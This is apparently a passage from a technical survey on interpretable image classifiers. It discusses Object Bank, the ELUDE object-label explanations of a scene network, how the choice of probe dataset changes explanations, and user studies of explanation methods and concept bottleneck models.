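The first stage of Object Bank runs 177 detectors over each photograph. Li and colleagues report 200, but the size of their feature list fits 177, the number given in the longer journal version, *Object Bank* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2013). The detectors cover tables, cars and people, as well as sky and water. The researchers trained each one on 100 to 200 images in which people had drawn boxes around the object, and used the same detectors for every task.

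Each of the 177 detectors looks for its object at 12 sizes and scores how well every part of the photograph matches. The program then takes the whole image, a 2 × 2 grid and a 4 × 4 grid, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 regions. For each detector and size, it keeps the highest score in each region, so the second stage receives 177 × 12 × 21 = 44,604 numbers. One of them might be the highest score for a small sailboat in the lower left quarter. The second stage computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each scene.

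Object Bank is therefore closer to a concept bottleneck whose concepts are objects than to a list of detected objects. It never determines whether a sailboat is present or how many there are. Li and colleagues also tried a version that kept only the location each detector found and its score. The table shows the percentage accuracy of both versions and the best earlier method they cite.

| Collection | Object Bank | Detected objects only | Best earlier method |
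|---|---|---|---|
| 15-Scene (15 kinds of place) | 80.9 | 62.0 | 81.1 |
| UIUC-Sports (8 kinds of event) | 76.3 | 54 | 73.4 |
| MIT Indoor (67 kinds of room) | 37.6 | 25.1 | 26 |

The paper lists the figures 54 and 25.1 the other way round. This is almost certainly a mistake, because with the figures in that order the reduced version would beat the full one by 16 points on indoor scenes.

Reducing the responses to detections lowers accuracy by 12 to 22 points. Some of the lost information is legitimate, since a weak response can come from a half-hidden boat. But a sailboat detector may also respond weakly to roofs and mountain peaks, and a second stage that receives 252 numbers per object can learn to use those responses. As a control, the researchers replaced the trained detectors with random ones of the same structure, and accuracy fell clearly, so training the detectors on objects was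 useful. The names may still be wrong, because a "sailboat" detector that responds to roofs would also outperform a random one.

When the second stage received the true names of the objects in each picture, it classified all the sports events correctly. With true names, it reached 90% accuracy on nine kinds of scene from another collection, LabelMe. The names therefore contain enough information to classify the sports photographs, and the errors come from the detectors. The 100% may be somewhat inflated, because a person who recognises a game of polo is likely to call the stick a polo mallet, which reveals the event.

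The position of objects matters more for some scenes than for others. In the 2013 experiments, adding features from smaller regions to those from the whole image raised accuracy on sports events only from 81.1% to 82.0%, but raised it on indoor scenes from 36.2% to 42.6%. A horse anywhere in the picture suggests polo, whereas an office and a computer room can contain the same desks, chairs and screens in different arrangements.

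To make the classifier easier to read, Li and colleagues added a penalty that pushes all of an object's weights to zero together. This let them drop 75% of the features and keep at most 45 objects, while losing less than three points of accuracy. About 11,000 numbers remain, too many for a person to add up. Most of the objects with large weights make sense, such as "sailboat" and "sky" for sailing. "Fork" also has a non-zero weight for beaches, which the researchers don't explain. As with the kites in the protest photographs, the detector may respond to something other than forks, or a fork may count against the label.

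By 2013, naming objects no longer gave a clear advantage in accuracy. Li and colleagues report that four methods that learned their own unnamed features reached 79.4% to 85.7% on the sports events, compared with 84.5% for a version of Object Bank customised for that collection. End-to-end networks went further by adjusting every layer to the scene labels, while Object Bank's detectors stayed fixed and each new object needed its own set of images with boxes. These differences probably explain why end-to-end networks displaced Object Bank. Even with modern components, objects can add little to scene recognition, and on SUN397 the gain was less than half a point.

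### Reproducing a scene classifier with object labels

In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a ResNet18 that other researchers had trained end to end to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They tested how often a weighted sum of object labels would give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer was correct. They used 19,733 photographs from ADE20k, a collection in which people have labelled objects and their parts.

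Let xᵢ be a photograph, ŷᵢ the scene that the network predicts for it and A(xᵢ) a row of yes-or-no object labels made by people. Let f(xᵢ) be the unnamed numbers in the network's last internal layer. The method has two steps:

1. Choose weights W for the object labels that minimise Σᵢ CE(ŷᵢ, W A(xᵢ)) + λ‖W‖₁. CE is cross-entropy, measured here against the network's answer, and the second term keeps the number of labels small.
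2. Keep W fixed and add a correction from the unnamed features. Choose U and V to minimise Σᵢ CE(ŷᵢ, W A(xᵢ) + V U f(xᵢ)), where U condenses the features into r numbers and V weights those numbers for each scene.

The order matters because, if the researchers fitted both parts at once, the explanation could copy the network's own last layer without using the object labels.

The 365 scenes were first reduced to two classes, indoors and outdoors. Six labels were enough to reproduce 95.7% of the network's answers. Sky (+2.14), tree (+1.44) and building (+0.87) count towards outdoors, while floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32) and ceiling (−0.61) count towards indoors. Leaving aside the constant term, a photograph with sky, a tree and a wall scores 2.26, which is positive, so the explanation predicts outdoors.

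With 16 classes, such as "workplace" or "shopping and dining", the object labels reproduced only 46.2% of the network's answers. Part of the drop comes from the photographs. When the researchers retrained the network's last layer on ADE20k to reproduce the network's original answers, it matched 78.0% of them, compared with 97.7% for two classes. These figures are practical ceilings for any explanation fitted to the same images. The labels came within two points of the ceiling for two classes but fell 32 points short for 16.

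The results behind this average also varied widely between classes. The labels reproduced 99.0% of the network's "home or hotel" answers and 93.5% of those for commercial buildings and towns, but only 14.2% for workplaces. For seven of the 16 classes, they never reproduced the network's answer. ADE20k contains many pictures of homes, so an explanation that always answered "home or hotel" might also match a respectable share of the network's answers, but the study gives no figure for this.

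Adding four unnamed numbers raised the share from 46.2% to over 70%, and adding eight raised it to over 75%. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the photographs with the highest and lowest values to find out what the numbers represented. Some showed castle-like buildings, and others showed shop windows or people eating. These could become new labels, but a name chosen from a few pictures needs the same checks as any other concept name.

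The researchers used 660 labels for all 365 scenes and report that labels alone reproduced an even smaller share of the network's answers. Even with 32 unnamed numbers added, the explanation matched just over 65% of the answers, and with 64, just over 70%. Of the 121 scenes the network predicted more than 25 times each, the labels alone never produced 46, including "arcade". The labels worked well for eight scenes, including bedrooms, kitchens, streets and highways.

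A matching answer doesn't show that the network used the object. The network might recognise a bedroom from the texture of the bedding, and the label "bed" would still reproduce its answer. A weighted sum can also miss object information that the network does use, such as the number of chairs or the combination of a chair and no person. The 46.2% therefore measures how well simple object labels reproduce the network's answers, and the share of decisions that depend on objects could be higher or lower.

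### The same test on a concept bottleneck

Ramaswamy and colleagues also applied the method to one of Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bird bottlenecks. Using the true attribute labels, they could reproduce only 29.4% of its answers, hardly more than the 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet18 trained on the same birds. For each species, they also compared the ten most important attributes in their explanation with the ten that had the largest weights in the bottleneck. On average, the lists shared two attributes.

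This is weaker evidence than it first seems that the bottleneck doesn't decide from its named attributes, because the attribute labels themselves are part of the problem. The researchers apparently used the original annotations of what was visible in each photograph, since the species-wide lists alone would have identified almost every species. Saralajew and colleagues could identify the species from those annotations in only 37.5% of photographs. The explanation also had only about 17 training photographs per species.

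The comparison between the two networks avoids most of these difficulties because both had the same labels. Training a network to predict attributes made its answers only three points easier to reproduce from those attributes. It also made the answers simpler, in that eight extra numbers were enough to reproduce over 80% of them, whereas the ordinary network needed 32. For the bottleneck, those eight numbers are combinations of its own attribute scores, so the exact scores contain much information that the yes-or-no annotations lack. Leakage would produce this result, though annotation errors would contribute too.

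### Another dataset, another explanation

An explanation fitted to labelled photographs depends on which photographs the researchers choose. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022) by explaining the same scene network twice, once with ADE20k and once with 10,103 photographs from Pascal. Each explanation was again a weighted sum of object labels.

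| Scene | Important objects with ADE20k | Important objects with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The network is the same in both columns, so the differences come entirely from the photographs and their labels. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A reader who saw only the Pascal explanation might conclude that the network associates cornfields with dogs.

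Other kinds of explanation had the same problem. Network Dissection names a unit in a network after the labelled object that best matches the places where the unit is active. It named one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The names differed greatly for 60 of 123 units according to the main text, and for 69 according to the appendix. The appendix reports that only seven of the 69 units responded strongly to both objects, so that would explain few of the differences.

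The researchers recommend using labelled photographs that resemble the network's training images. When they retrained the network's last layer to copy its original answers for all 365 scenes, the retrained version matched 75.7% of them on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. ADE20k is therefore the better choice for this network, although explanations based on it still cover only part of what the network does.

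A two-stage classifier avoids some of this difficulty because researchers can read the weights directly from its second stage instead of estimating them on other pictures. But permutation importance still depends on the pictures, as the protest classifier's results for cars in different countries showed.

### Bathtubs and bathrooms

Explaining "bathroom" with "bathtub" suggests that the network first recognises the bathtub and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the objects in such explanations are easier to learn than the scenes. They trained a linear classifier for each object on the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet18 and compared the results with how well the scene network recognises its classes.

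Median average precision, adjusted as if every object and scene were equally common, was 7.6% for the labelled concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, the medians were 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts that an existing method used to explain it, which ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". In a random sample of ten scenes, every scene's explanation included at least one concept that scored lower than the scene itself.

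The comparison favours the scenes, because researchers had trained a whole network to recognise them but trained only a linear classifier on fixed features for each object. Features from the scene network gave similar results, which makes the gap more convincing, but a better object detector might still find bathtubs much more reliably.

If the network does recognise bathrooms more easily than bathtubs, it could even work in reverse, recognising the room from its tiles and layout and then inferring the bathtub. The bird bottlenecks did something similar when they scored the colour of a hidden tail.

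### How many concepts people can check

The first user study, also from *Overlooked Factors*, recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw photographs of scenes and chose which of four possible scenes they thought the network had predicted for each. Three of the four groups ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present, and a program turned the ticks into a score for each possible scene. The fourth group worked from ten example images per scene instead.

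| Explanation | Participants | Concepts in the image that people found | Network's answer identified | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | 25 | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

In the concept groups, an answer counted as correct if the participant's ticks gave the highest score to the scene the network had predicted. The researchers used only photographs for which correct ticks would produce this result, so every error in these groups came from a participant overlooking an object, ticking one that wasn't there or disagreeing with the original annotators. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

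The concepts offered little advantage over the example images. With 25 people per group and wide variation between individuals, a difference of five points could easily be due to chance. The concepts also took longer to use.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts. The evidence for that number is mainly what participants preferred. When they could choose between explanations of different lengths, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. No participants did the recognition task with 64 concepts, and the share of answers they identified hardly changed between 8 and 32. They did find fewer of the concepts in longer explanations, with the largest drop between 8 and 16. Any limit in this range is too low for people to read all 112 bird attributes, let alone the 1,203 object names in the protest classifier.

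### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Ideally, an explanation helps a user notice when the classifier is wrong. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in 19 studies with 50 people each, again from Mechanical Turk. Of the four methods tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with prototypes, which are small patches from training photographs. None of the four uses named objects or concepts.

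In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw four possible predictions, each with an explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The table shows the results for birds. Guessing would give 25% in the last column.

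| Method | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right | Correct option picked when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Grad-CAM's heat maps helped least when the model's prediction was wrong. In those cases, participants who saw them picked the correct option only 26.4% of the time, although Grad-CAM looks useful in the last column.

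*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) questions the HIVE results for prototypes. It objects that the questionnaires ask for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, on which people differ widely, and that participants saw the prototypes sorted by class and without the scores that the model uses. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because trial participants found the full versions overwhelming, so a fuller display might be more faithful to the model but of no use to these users.

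Participants still liked having explanations, even though the explanations rarely helped them catch an error in these studies. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before participants would choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones.

### Concept bottlenecks as decision support

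Koh and colleagues tested concept corrections only with simulated users who never made mistakes. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested such corrections with 705 people recruited through the research platform Prolific.

In one study, 363 participants decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", whose presence is partly a matter of judgement. In the other, 342 participants decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using visible features such as a striped chest. Each bottleneck had six concepts, which its second stage combined in a weighted sum.

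The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of support. Everyone classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The table shows how many items participants classified correctly.

| Support from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

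For birds, people did significantly better with concepts than without support, while the label alone gave no significant improvement. However, neither concept group did significantly better than the label group in either study. Someone who accepted every label from the model would have scored 80%, only three points below the best groups.

For emails, concepts did help people resist the model's errors. When the model was wrong, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The bird study found no such effect. For birds that the model misclassified, its published averages suggest that people without support were right about 69% of the time, compared with 60% for people who could change the concepts. That difference was not significant, and the 69% is imprecise because of rounding.

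The participants changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. For birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, and for emails, 22% and 9%. Unlike in the simulations, most of the wrong concepts stayed uncorrected. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded those inactive participants, accuracy for birds rose from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049). This is the main evidence that interaction helps users more than an unexplained label, but it is weak. The exclusion undoes the random assignment, because people who change concepts may be more careful in general. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, but carefulness could matter more for birds, where the task is unfamiliar and the features are clearly visible.

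Conditions in the bird study were also favourable. The researchers chose photographs that showed all six features and checked the annotations by hand, so participants didn't encounter the problems that undermine other bird experiments, such as hidden wings and labels applied to a whole species. A classifier for 200 species would need many more concepts, and users would find them harder to check.

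Being able to correct the model didn't make people trust it more. In both studies, participants who changed concepts agreed slightly less than the label group that the system could outperform a novice. That would be reasonable if they had noticed that the model often misidentified what was in the picture.

Bogani and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues, in which lay users played blackjack with help from a concept bottleneck. Changing concepts seemed to help, particularly when the model was inaccurate, but each group had only 13 people. A second part of the study gave dermatology specialists a realistic image task. It had no group that worked unaided or saw only the label, so it can't show whether the concepts improved the specialists' decisions.
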